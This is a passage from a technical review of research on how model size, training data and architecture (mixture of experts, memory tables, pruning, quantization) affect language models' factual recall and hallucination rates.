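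Newer models show the same pattern. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored each reference from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 dense models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the parameter count in billions and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a stand-in for its frequency in the training text. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. By these coefficients, a tenfold increase in parameters helps about as much as a topic with 1,600 times as many published works.

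The formula accounts for 60% of the variance in quality, of which size alone accounts for 42%. Models with the same parameter count but different training differed by as much as 0.23 in quality. The study is consistent with the retraining experiment, but it is observational, so it cannot establish a cause by itself.

Larger models recalled lesser-known papers. The real papers named by the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. At the small end of the range, a 1-billion-parameter Llama listed nine political science references, eight of which were the same book with different years.

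Even very large models had gaps. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with only 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic. Kandpal and colleagues had estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on rare questions, though their introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example. Extrapolations this distant are poor forecasts, but both suggest that increasing size alone is a very inefficient way to learn rare facts. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) likewise describes failures on rare knowledge that persist even as average performance improves.

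Accuracy depends on how often the training text states the particular fact, not on how famous its subject is. A famous bridge appears in thousands of documents, but few of them mention the year it opened. Li found that models gave the names of prominent institutions and places correctly 73% of the time but their founding years only 47% of the time. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%.

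### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

Li used this link between obscure facts and parameter count to estimate the sizes of closed models, and at first put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that the code raised negative scores to zero, which favored small models, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. When they corrected both problems, the estimates for the largest closed models fell from around 10 trillion to around 1.5 trillion parameters. Li conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models.

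The link between size and knowledge among open models held up under the check, and so did the finding that newer models recall facts little better than older ones of the same size. In Li's revised analysis of 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by only 0.13 percentage points a month, which is indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, it rose by about 2 points a month. Newer small models therefore reason much better than older ones of the same size but apparently recall no more obscure facts, as we would expect if size limits how much a model can store. Rising refusal rates could hide some improvement in recall.

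Nikolić's lower bounds on the size of closed models suggest large growth between generations at some developers and a fairly fixed ceiling at others.

### What the controlled experiment leaves out

The knowledge-graph experiment removed most confounds by simplifying the task. Its largest model had 1.61 billion parameters, about a thousandth of DeepSeek V4 Pro's total. The training text had no ambiguous wording, no conflicting claims and no fact repeated within an epoch. The repetition in ordinary text probably makes common facts easier to learn, so chatbots in general do not necessarily need the 20 epochs or the tenfold increase in size. The experiment also provides little evidence about other kinds of hallucination, such as misreporting a supplied document.

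The models had no post-training and could not abstain, so they could hallucinate less only by answering more questions correctly. Released models can decline to answer, and how often they do so varies widely, even among small models. When Google's smaller Gemma models failed to answer one of Li's more obscure questions correctly, they gave a wrong answer rather than declining 89–97% of the time. For GPT-5 nano and mini, the figure was 3–4%.

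## Experiments that change the training-data mix

Hron and colleagues trained their models on text that repeated every fact equally often, and the larger models hallucinated less on it. Ordinary training text repeats facts much less evenly and contains a lot of material with few facts of any kind. Several groups have since trained models on text mixed in proportions they chose. In one experiment, larger models learned facts that smaller ones missed entirely, while in another, larger models made more errors of a particular kind. The lower bound on hallucination based on facts that appear only once depends on the data, not on model size.

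### Common facts that override rare ones

A language model asked for a famous singer in North Korea may name Kim Jong Un, a politician. "North Korea" predicts his name so strongly that the word "singer" has little effect. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, called this "knowledge overshadowing" and found that it grew with the imbalance between the common association and the rare one. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) added model size as a factor.

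To control the data completely, the researchers trained models from scratch on sentences made of random tokens. The sentences in each group shared most of their tokens and differed in only a few. In English, a group might be five sentences about different events that all have the answer "Dubai", and a sixth in nearly the same words with the answer "Istanbul". Overshadowing occurs when the model answers "Dubai" to the sixth. No training sentence gives a wrong answer, so the model cannot have copied the error from its data.

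The experiments varied popularity, relative length and model size, one at a time. Popularity is the number of common sentences for each rare one, and it ranged from 2 to 100. Relative length is the number of tokens in a prompt divided by the number that set it apart. The singer question has a relative length of 7, because only one of its seven words is distinctive. The ten models had between 160 million and 13 billion parameters. For each, Zhang and colleagues calculated a relative hallucination rate:

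R = (share of rare prompts that get the common answer) ÷ (share of common prompts that get the common answer)

If a model gives the common answer to 90% of the common prompts and 45% of the rare ones, R is 50%. In the experiments, R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each factor. For a model with S parameters, the law is

R = γ log(S ÷ S₀)

where γ and S₀ are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of size therefore adds the same amount to R.

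Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that larger models do worse here because they are better at compressing text into general patterns. In the example, the pattern "sentences like these end in Dubai" is right five times out of six, and a model that relies on it may miss the exception. The paper also gives a mathematical argument for why popularity and length should strengthen the common pattern, but it does not cover size.

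Larger models had little chance to benefit from their extra capacity because there were only 11,800 synthetic sentences. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, even the smallest model could store about 27,000 bits per sentence. In the knowledge-graph experiment, by contrast, the smallest models were far too small for their data.

The law also did fairly well when the researchers fine-tuned existing models (trained them further) on invented facts in ordinary English about dates, places, gender and logic. The lines fitted to the random-token data predicted the new rates with an average relative error of 8%. But the new data had the same artificial structure, with near-identical sentences in fixed ratios. The training procedure also changed with size. Models of up to 2.8 billion parameters learned from 16 examples at a time, while GPT-J-6B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B learned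 from one at a time, so their parameters changed 16 times as often over the same data. Both this difference and the use of different model families above 2.8 billion parameters confound the effect of size.

R can also rise without the model giving more wrong answers. A small model that answers every rare prompt with something other than the rare or the common answer is always wrong, but its R is zero. On natural text, larger models recall more of the rare facts, as Smith and colleagues found with scholarly references. Li reports that the logarithm of model size accounts for 98% of the variance in accuracy on rare facts within the BLOOM family. The overshadowing law is therefore best read as a claim about one kind of confusion, between facts that share most of their wording.

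Models make some of these errors even when they have stored the relevant information. Zhang and colleagues developed a decoding method that finds words in the prompt, such as "singer", that have too little influence on the answer, and then favors continuations that depend on them. On questions about when events happened, it raised Llama-2-7B-chat's share of correct answers from 41.4% to 65.0%. The method does not change the model's parameters, so the model must already have held information about many of the facts it got wrong.

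### Facts that a small model never learns

A fact competes for a model's capacity with everything else in the training text, including unrelated material. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, measured this by mixing invented biographies, modeled on those of Allen-Zhu and Li, into web text. The models used the design of Pythia, a family of open research models, and had between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model completed sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and only an exact match counted as correct. The models could not abstain, so they almost always answered wrongly when they had not learned a fact.

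A 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 10% to 25% of its training text. Its accuracy began to rise steadily only when the share passed 30%. A 410-million-parameter model that had to learn 1.28 million biographies got almost every question wrong at a share of 30%, but answered 80% correctly at 40%. These thresholds are not directly comparable, because the larger model had four times as many people to learn. When the researchers changed only the model size, accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain size and then jumped to above 60%. With a larger share of biographies, the jump came at a smaller model size.

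The small models had enough space for the biographies. At about 50 bits a person, 320,000 biographies take up about 16 million bits, and a 70-million-parameter model can hold around 140 million. More training did not help much. At a share of 20%, Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long, until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, and its accuracy was still near zero. Above a share of 40%, halving the share roughly doubled the training that the model needed to reach a given accuracy. Below 40%, the training needed grew exponentially or faster as the share fell.

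Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing training to packing a knapsack with whatever is worth most for its weight. A model reduces its prediction errors most by storing information it can use often. A common pattern in web text helps predict many tokens, while a birth date helps only when that person's biography comes up. If the biographies are rare enough, even the least useful web pattern that fits in the model is worth more than any of them, so the model does best by storing none. All the biographies appear equally often, so they become worth storing at about the same point, which makes the change abrupt.

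A larger model has already stored the most useful web patterns and gains less from the next one, so rarer facts become worth storing. If M is the model's size, the theory predicts

lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact ∝ 1 ÷ M^(α+1)

where α describes how quickly errors on web text fall as models grow. To test this, the researchers made some of 10,000 biographies much more frequent than others, with all of them together making up 1% of the text. The theory predicted an exponent of 1.28 and the measured value was 1.15. At that value, a model with ten times as many parameters can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

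Released models show a similar pattern. Gu and colleagues tested models on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often a fact appears in training text. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, the popularity a fact needed for models to answer reliably generally fell as size increased, although at different rates. The formula Smith and colleagues fitted to scholarly references implies a similar trade-off. Under this formula, a dense model with 70 billion parameters reaches a quality of 0.5 on topics with about 220,000 published works, while one with 405 billion reaches it on topics with about 800. Both comparisons are observational, whereas the biography experiments varied frequency separately from size, but on simpler data.

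Larger size therefore helps with rare facts here, although it made overshadowing worse. The errors probably had different causes. In the biography experiment, each biography had a distinctive name but competed with web text for limited capacity, and a larger model has more capacity. In the overshadowing experiment, the models had plenty of capacity but struggled to distinguish a rare prompt from common ones that differed by a few tokens.

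The knapsack theory also suggests that a small model might learn more from fewer facts. Gu and colleagues tested this with the 1.28 million biographies and a 410-million-parameter model, which had learned almost none of them even when they made up 30% of the training data. When the researchers removed three quarters of the biographies and repeated the rest more often, the model correctly answered 23.5% of the questions about the full set, close to the 25% it could have reached by learning every remaining biography. Keeping 56% of the biographies raised its accuracy to 39.8%, but keeping 62.5% dropped it to near zero. In a separate test with real Wikipedia biographies, adding short summaries of the key facts helped a model learn up to 20 times as many of those facts, with the biographies' total share held at 10%.

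Shares of 10% to 40% are much higher than those in real training text. Wikipedia, for example, supplied less than 0.1% of the training tokens for OLMo 2, an open model. In the theory, learning depends on how often each fact appears, so the same competition should occur at lower shares in larger models. But real facts vary in frequency and difficulty, so a model's average accuracy on them would probably rise smoothly even if it learned each one abruptly. A source that adds nothing to a small model may still be valuable in a larger one, which is a problem for developers who test a data mix on a small model first.

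### A floor that parameter count does not lower

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, first proved the lower bound on hallucination based on facts that appear only once in the training text. The bound covers arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday, which a model cannot infer from the rest of its training text.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a source remains unseen. If 30% of the factual statements in a large sample occur exactly once, then about 30% of further statements from the same source will be new. A calibrated model must therefore assign a total probability of about 30% to statements it has not seen. Because it cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and far more of them are false, nearly all of that 30% goes to falsehoods.

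In its simplest form, the bound holds for at least 99% of possible training sets and is

hallucination rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ plausible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √n

where n is the number of training documents. The hallucination rate is the probability that the model generates a falsehood when it writes without a prompt. The "share seen once" is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by n, so it is a share of mentions and not of distinct facts. If ten documents mention one lunch eight times and two others once each, the share is 20%, even though two of the three lunches appear only once.

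Suppose that a million documents state one fact each and that 300,000 of these facts appear only once. Suppose also that the model's miscalibration is 5 percentage points and that there are a million plausible falsehoods for every fact. The hallucination rate is then at least

30% − 5% − 0.03% − 0.7% ≈ 24.3%

The formula applies to any architecture and training method, and a larger model with the same data and miscalibration has the same floor.

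Several of the bound's assumptions are idealized. Each document contains at most one arbitrary fact, every statement in the training data is true, and the documents are drawn independently from an unchanging source. The simplest form of the bound also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without the frequency assumption, one error term grows with corpus size, so with enough documents the bound no longer rules anything out.

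The bound also depends on the number of plausible falsehoods. A birthday has only 364 wrong answers, so the third term alone would subtract 82 percentage points and leave no useful bound. Kalai and colleagues fixed this in a 2025 preprint, which also covers prompts and training examples with the answer "I don't know". For birthdays, their version subtracts only about half a point for the number of wrong answers. With 100 million training examples, 20% of them birthdays seen once, and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 18.0%. They also prove that a calibrated model with an error rate of at most 20.1% exists in this case, so the lower bound is close to the lowest error rate such a model can achieve. A model too small to store the repeated birthdays could still have a much higher error rate.

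The bound does not cover many errors that people call hallucinations. It does not apply to sums or other facts that follow from a rule. It also does not explain errors on facts that the training text repeats, such as the titles of published papers, which usually appear in several places. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may explain why models invent references, in which case size would matter. There is also no such statistical reason for a model to misreport a document that the user supplied.

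Post-training can also push a model's hallucination rate below the floor by making the model less calibrated. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme case of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and returns "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, but it predicts text poorly. More training text might not lower the floor, because in many natural collections of data the share of items that appear exactly once stays about the same as the collection grows.

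### Changing how many facts appear once

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) varied the share of training facts that appeared only once and measured how often models hallucinated. They first used a very simple model of film records that predicts each entry, such as the director, from the one before it. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. They then fine-tuned two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, both older language model families, on invented biographies. These models also hallucinated less when fewer of the facts appeared only once.

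They also tested the effect of miscalibration by repeating some training examples. In the smallest T5 model, where about 28% of facts appeared once, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut the hallucination rate by roughly 40%. The effect varied by architecture, with late repetition reducing hallucination in both T5 models but increasing it in both GPT-2 models. Early repetition cut the GPT-2 models' rates by 8–10%.

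Repetition makes a model overconfident about the repeated facts, so it generates them more often and generates facts it barely knows less often. This lowers the share of false statements in open-ended text, but it helps less when a user asks for a particular person's birthday. After the late repetition, the T5 model's accuracy on prompted questions stopped improving, whereas under ordinary training it kept rising slowly. The lower hallucination rate therefore came mainly from a change in which facts the model generated.

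### Models trained on synthetic text

Developers increasingly use language models to write training text for other models, which lets them choose the facts it contains and how often it repeats them. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a 13-billion-parameter model that Microsoft trained only on such synthetic text, repeating each source more than 20 times. The model beat phi-3-medium, a model of similar size that had also learned from web text, on most benchmarks. But it did much worse on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and Microsoft found that models trained only on synthetic text hallucinated more. The comparison is imperfect because the synthetic text included new sources that phi-3-medium had not seen.

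*It's All Training* (2026), by the French company Pleias and several universities, describes a more tightly controlled set of models. It builds partly on a finding by Allen-Zhu and Li that a mix of one part useful text to seven parts junk cuts a model's capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. The researchers built a training set called SYNTH from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, with about 100 questions and answers for each passage. In 20% of the examples, the right response is to refuse, correct the question or hedge. The models have no separate post-training, so their facts and their tendency to abstain both come from the same text.

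The researchers asked each model about 500 subjects from those articles and checked its claims against Wikipedia. Of the claims that Wikipedia either supported or contradicted, 57% were false for a model with 56 million parameters, 35% for one with 321 million and 21% for one with 594 million. The rate was 18% for a mixture-of-experts model with 13.2 billion total parameters. Larger models did better, but they also differed in design and amount of training text. Qwen3-0.6B, which is about the same size as the 594-million-parameter model, had a rate of 34% after training on more than 200 times as much text. However, the test favors the SYNTH models because its subjects come from their training articles.

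On 600 subjects from outside those articles, the SYNTH mixture-of-experts model abstained 67% of the time, compared with 20% on familiar subjects. When it answered, 38% of its checkable claims were false. OLMoE-1B-7B, which was trained on web text and also has about 1 billion active parameters, abstained only 7% of the time, and 19% of its checkable claims were false. If each answer contained one checkable claim, the SYNTH model would make fewer false claims per 100 subjects than OLMoE (about 13 versus 18) despite its higher error rate, because it answers less often. It would also make fewer true claims (about 20 versus 75).

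The most likely reason the SYNTH model abstains so often is that its training text contains refusals and hedges. But the paper does not report a version trained without them, and OLMoE differs from the SYNTH model in its post-training as well as its data. A better-controlled experiment tested the reasoning that SYNTH includes before each answer, which uses symbols to mark claims as certain or uncertain. The researchers retrained the 594-million-parameter model without this reasoning but kept the questions, the answers and the amount of training the same. Its TruthfulQA score fell by 9.1 points, while its factual recall fell by only 0.5. Changing the data therefore made the model less truthful even though its size stayed the same.

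Models with 321 million parameters or more gave less accurate answers when most of the symbols in their reasoning marked uncertainty. The 56-million-parameter model made about 9% fewer claims in such cases, but those claims were no less accurate than the ones it marked as certain.

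## Models of the same size built in different ways

Experiments that keep the training text fixed and change how the model is built show that architecture strongly affects how many facts a model recalls for a given amount of computation. But most of these experiments score only correct answers, so they can't show whether a model that lacks a fact invents one or abstains. Most of the direct evidence on hallucination comes from studies that remove parameters after training.

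### How routing works

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately and probably holds most of the stored facts. A mixture-of-experts model replaces this single network with many, called experts, and adds a router.

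When a token reaches such a layer, the model represents it as a list of numbers, h. The router calculates a score for every expert from h, selects the few with the highest scores and runs only those. It then adds up their outputs, as *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out:

output = sum over the selected experts of g(h) × Expert(h)

where g(h) is the weight the router gives each expert. If it gives one expert a weight of 0.7 and another 0.3, the output is 70% of the first expert's result plus 30% of the second's. The remaining experts do nothing for this token, but they may hold facts that other tokens will need. Nobody assigns subjects to experts, because the router learns its scores during training.

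This arrangement suits memorization because a model needs somewhere to keep every fact but needs only a few of them at a time. Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, proved a version of this for a one-layer model that must memorize n random examples. The router can spread the examples across K experts, so that each memorizes about n/K. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the model then needs

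active parameters ≈ n/K + K × m

total parameters ≈ n + K × m

where m is the width, the length of the list h. The K × m term is for the router, which has to score every expert. With a million examples, 100 experts and a width of 100, the model needs about 20,000 active parameters out of a total of about a million. A dense model also needs about a million, and uses all of them on every token.

Reasoning is harder to divide among experts. The same paper proves that a one-layer model needs a minimum width to decide whether two points in a network are connected by a two-step path, and that adding experts cannot make up for a smaller width.

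### More experts help recall more than reasoning

Jelassi and colleagues trained models on invented phone books with 100,000 to 3 million entries and recorded the largest one that each model could recall with at least 90% accuracy. The size of that phone book depended on the model's total number of parameters, regardless of how many were active. One mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times as many. When the task was to find the shortest path through a network of 50 points, adding experts helped little, and accuracy depended on the number of active parameters.

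They found the same split after training models on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary text. On five sets of factual questions, mixture-of-experts models scored about as well on average as dense models with the same total parameters, although they used much less computation per token. They did worse than those dense models on commonsense and mathematics tests. This supports Li's finding that total parameters predict factual accuracy better than active parameters do, and the evidence is stronger because the models were trained on the same data.

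Liew, Shinzato and Dong (2026), in *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*, found that performance depends on sparsity as well as total parameters. Sparsity is the number of experts divided by the number that process each token. At a given total size, models that used a larger share of their experts for each token performed better. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) reports that a carefully designed mixture-of-experts model can beat a dense one with the same total parameters and training computation. The mixture-of-experts model uses less computation per token, so it must process more tokens to reach the same total computation, and the researchers reused training data to supply them.

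There appears to be no published experiment that trains dense and mixture-of-experts models on the same text and compares how often they invent answers. The phone-book test cannot provide this comparison because its models were trained only on names followed by numbers. A model that could not recall a number had no way to indicate that.

### Looking facts up in a table

Some designs store part of a model's knowledge in a large table and read only a few entries at a time. In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) replaced the feed-forward networks in three layers of a Meta model with a shared table of learned keys and values. Each of these layers turns a token's hidden state into a query, finds the keys most similar to that query, and adds up the matching values, weighted by similarity.

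Comparing every query with a million keys would be slow, so Berges and colleagues used a shortcut from *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019). Each key consists of two halves, one from each of two short lists. With 1,024 half-keys in each list, the model can address 1,024 × 1,024, or about a million, entries by comparing the query with only 2,048 half-keys and combining the best matches.

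The table adds almost no computation, so the fair comparison is with the dense model it extends. A dense model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 32.6 out of 100 on TriviaQA, under a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words. Adding a table of a million entries brought the total to 3.4 billion parameters and raised the score to 42.9. On Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, accuracy rose from 7.8% to 13.7%. Adding a much larger table to an 8-billion-parameter model raised its TriviaQA score by less, from 63.6 to 68.2.

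Table parameters seem to add less knowledge than ordinary ones. With 64 million entries in its table, the 1.3-billion-parameter model had 139 billion parameters in total and scored 62.1 on TriviaQA. Llama 2 7B, a dense model with a twentieth as many parameters, scored 64.0, although it had trained on twice as much text with ten times the computation. Total parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how much models know when they store knowledge in different ways.

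The study also included a mixture-of-experts model with 3.5 billion parameters, which scored 31.5, slightly below the dense model. This conflicts with the results of Jelassi and colleagues, but the mixture-of-experts model may have been a weak baseline because its routing changed between training and testing. During training, each expert selected which tokens to process, while in testing, each token went to its single highest-scoring expert.

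### How Engram works

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a table developed at DeepSeek and Peking University whose entries are looked up using the text itself. According to the paper, an ordinary transformer uses several layers to recognize a familiar phrase. In one example, a model reading "Diana, Princess of Wales" first represents "Wales" as a country, then as part of a title, and identifies the person only at the sixth layer. A table could supply much of this information immediately.

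Engram first merges variants of a token, such as capitalized and lower-case forms. At each position, it then takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens. A fixed arithmetic rule, called a hash function, converts each sequence into a row number in a table. Possible sequences far outnumber rows, so unrelated phrases sometimes share a row. To limit the confusion, Engram does this eight times for each sequence, with different rules and separate tables, and joins all the rows into one list of numbers, e.

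The retrieved rows may still be wrong for the context, since a short phrase can have several meanings. Engram therefore calculates a gate

α = σ(q · k ÷ √d)

Here q and k are lists of d numbers, with q computed from the model's current representation of the text and k from e. The product q · k is large when the two lists match, and σ again turns the result into a number, α, between 0 and 1. Engram multiplies the retrieved information by α before adding it to the model's representation, so a poor match has little effect. The value of α was highest on completed names and stock phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

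A router cannot select experts until the model has computed h, but Engram's row numbers depend only on the tokens. The computer can therefore fetch rows in advance from ordinary memory, which is cheaper and more plentiful than the memory on a graphics chip. Keeping a table of 100 billion parameters there slowed the model by less than 3%.

Cheng and colleagues trained four models on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. Each used 3.8 billion active parameters, so the computation per token was equal.

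| | Dense | Mixture of experts | Engram | Larger Engram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 4.1 billion | 26.7 billion | 26.7 billion | 39.5 billion |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 33.0% | 48.8% | 50.7% | 51.8% |
| PopQA (facts) | 15.1% | 19.2% | 19.4% | 21.2% |
| BBH (reasoning) | 42.8% | 50.9% | 55.9% | 57.5% |

The smaller Engram model answered 17.7 percentage points more of the TriviaQA questions correctly than the dense model, but most of that gain came with the experts. Only the two middle columns compare different designs at the same total size. For the Engram model, the researchers removed 17 of the 72 routed experts in each layer and used the freed parameters for the Engram table. This added 1.9 points on TriviaQA, 5.0 on the reasoning test and 0.2 on PopQA, the last of which is small enough to be chance. The researchers suggest that the table helps reasoning because it frees the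 early layers from recognizing phrases.

The table still stored much of the model's factual knowledge. When the researchers switched it off after training, the TriviaQA score fell to 29% of its original level, while reading-comprehension scores fell only to 81–93% of theirs. Part of the drop may come from running the model without a component it was trained with. But the contrast suggests that recalling a fact and reading one from a supplied text depend on different parts of the model, so a change in architecture could affect factuality and faithfulness differently.

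### A memory sorted by subject

In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested a table of extra parameters that the model consults once for each question. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 groups by subject, split each group into 16, and repeated this until they had 65,536 groups at the fourth level. Groups at every level have their own blocks of parameters. For a question about a chemical element, the model uses its usual parameters plus the blocks for the broad subject and the relevant narrower subjects within it.

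The design is meant to protect rare facts. In an ordinary model, every document adjusts the same parameters, so later text can overwrite a fact that appeared only a few times in the training data. In this design, training on documents about football doesn't change the blocks for chemistry.

A 410-million-parameter model with a memory of 12.7 billion parameters, of which it loaded 50 million at a time, averaged 45.9% on seven knowledge tests. A model without the memory that had trained on the same number of tokens averaged 41.1%. These averages are only a rough measure of recall, because they mix factual questions with multiple-choice tests of common sense. In a narrower test, models had to give the atomic numbers of elements. On the elements that the training text mentioned least, accuracy rose from 17% to 83% when a 1.4-billion-parameter model had the memory. However, the study did not compare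 it with an equally trained model of that size without the memory.

### Better recall is not fewer inventions

None of these three memory studies reports a hallucination rate. Berges and colleagues mention fewer hallucinations only as a hope for future training methods.

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect extra storage to reduce hallucination. It treats a model as having to decide whether a statement is one of the facts it has learned, and argues that when storage is limited, the best strategy is to accept some false statements with confidence rather than forget facts or abstain. Nobody seems to have tested the prediction by adding a memory to a model and counting wrong answers and abstentions separately.

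Two papers come closer, but they test whether a model can detect hallucinations in text it is given. *MLP Memory* (2025) reports "hallucination reduction" based on HaluEval, which shows a model a piece of text and asks whether it contains a hallucination. Adding a memory raised accuracy by about 10 points on dialogue and on question answering, and by 2 points on summaries. In *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026), a newer memory raised average accuracy from 54.8% to 63.1%, where guessing would get about half right. A model can get better at spotting false text written by someone else and still invent just as much in its own answers.

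### Removing weights from a finished model

Pruning deletes the weights that seem to matter least, usually so that a model needs fewer resources to run. It also lets researchers change the number of working parameters while keeping the training data and post-training the same, which they cannot do by comparing released models. However, pruning damages the model, so a pruned model may behave differently from one that was small from the start.

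*Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to versions with half their weights removed by one of two pruning methods. The models summarized news articles, legal terms and medical trials, and three automatic measures estimated how well the source supported each summary. The pruned model scored significantly better than the original in 284 of 300 comparisons and worse in one.

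People also compared the original and pruned models' summaries of 100 news articles. For Llama-2 7B, the original model's summary contained more hallucinations in 31 pairs and the pruned model's in 14, a gap that chance would rarely produce. For Mistral 7B, the counts were 12 and 10, no real difference. These counts record which summary in a pair had more hallucinations, so they are not hallucination rates.

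Chrysostomou and colleagues suggest that pruning removes stored knowledge and so forces the model to rely more on the source. Consistent with this, the estimated risk of hallucination fell steadily as they removed more weights, and the summaries generally shared more wording with the source when half the weights were gone. The explanation also fits the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks on which larger models favored what they had memorized over what was in the prompt. But this evidence is correlational, and a model that has lost some of its ability to rephrase might also copy more. Pruned models may make fewer errors partly because their summaries say less. The pruned Llama-2 model left out more important information than the original in 18 pairs of summaries, and less in 5.

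This result covers only faithfulness to a source text. If pruning does remove stored facts, the pruned models should do worse on questions they have to answer from memory.

### Removing whole experts

A newer study found much less benefit. Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models*, removed entire experts from four models with 20 to 35 billion parameters. Most of their methods chose which experts to keep by measuring how much each one contributed on 128 biomedical examples. Three other language models then judged whether each summary was faithful to its source.

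On biomedical text, most methods of removing experts left hallucination rates roughly unchanged until half the experts were gone, though results varied by model. With half its experts removed, Nemotron 3 Nano's rate rose from 20.1% to 44.7% on one task, writing a related-work section from several abstracts. On general news, rates rose much sooner. GPT-OSS 20B hallucinated in 1.3% of summaries with all its experts and in 11.1% after losing three eighths of them. Qwen3.6 35B's rate rose from 2.7% to 12.2%, but only after it had lost five eighths.

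A likely explanation is that the researchers had kept the experts useful for biomedicine and discarded the rest. When they added general examples to the selection, Qwen3.6 with half its experts rose from 69% to 92% of its original performance on general tests, but its hallucination rate on news did not fall (6.0% against 3.1%, with wide variation between runs). Keeping the model's general abilities was therefore not enough to make its summaries more faithful.

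The study also casts some doubt on the earlier comparison of paired summaries. Judges picked Qwen3.6's related-work section as the more hallucinated of a pair in 51% of cases when half the model's experts were removed, but in only 20% when three quarters were removed. Yet the share of its sections containing a hallucination rose from 11.9% to 17.9%. By then the average length had dropped to 97 words, from 205 in the original model, and a shorter text can do better in such a comparison because it makes fewer claims. The pruned Llama-2 model may have benefited in the same way, since its summaries omitted more.

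The two studies' models also had different hallucination rates before pruning. The recent models hallucinated in only 1–3% of news summaries, so they had little room to improve. Small changes are also uncertain, because the automatic ratings barely matched human ratings on the 8 sampled summaries from lightly pruned models, though they matched well on those from heavily pruned models.

One part of the study tested something closer to making up facts from memory. Models often recognized nonsensical medical questions just as well after losing three quarters of their experts, but their ability to resist a wrong answer suggested in the prompt declined after fewer experts were removed.

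### Storing each weight less precisely

Quantization keeps every weight but stores it in fewer bits. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models lost capacity at 4 bits per parameter but not at 8, so heavy quantization might make a model lose some of its rarer facts. Few studies have measured the effect on hallucination directly. Yamaguchi and colleagues applied 4-bit quantization to the Qwen3.6 model that had already lost half its experts. Its hallucination rate barely changed on biomedical summaries, rising from 1.5% to 1.7% on medical trials and from 12.1% to 12.5% on related-work sections. On general news it rose from 3.1% to 7.8%, but the rates varied so much between the three runs that this could be noise. The test also covered only one pruned model, so it can't show what quantization does to an intact one.

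Results from small models may not carry over to large ones either. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer, Mary, is already in the text. The researchers disabled some of the components that retrieve the name, enough to cut the right name's lead in score over the wrong one by 0.5 if nothing compensated. Other components made up the whole loss in the smallest model, but 0.38 of the 0.5 remained in the largest.

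Gupta and colleagues compared equal amounts of damage to one mechanism, whereas removing half the weights may do less damage to a larger model. This could explain the apparent conflict with the summarization study, in which pruning affected summary quality less in Llama-2 70B than in the 7B version. Gupta and colleagues did not measure hallucination, but a model that answers from a document has to retrieve names from it in much the same way as in their test.

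## Hard factual questions where a model may decline to answer

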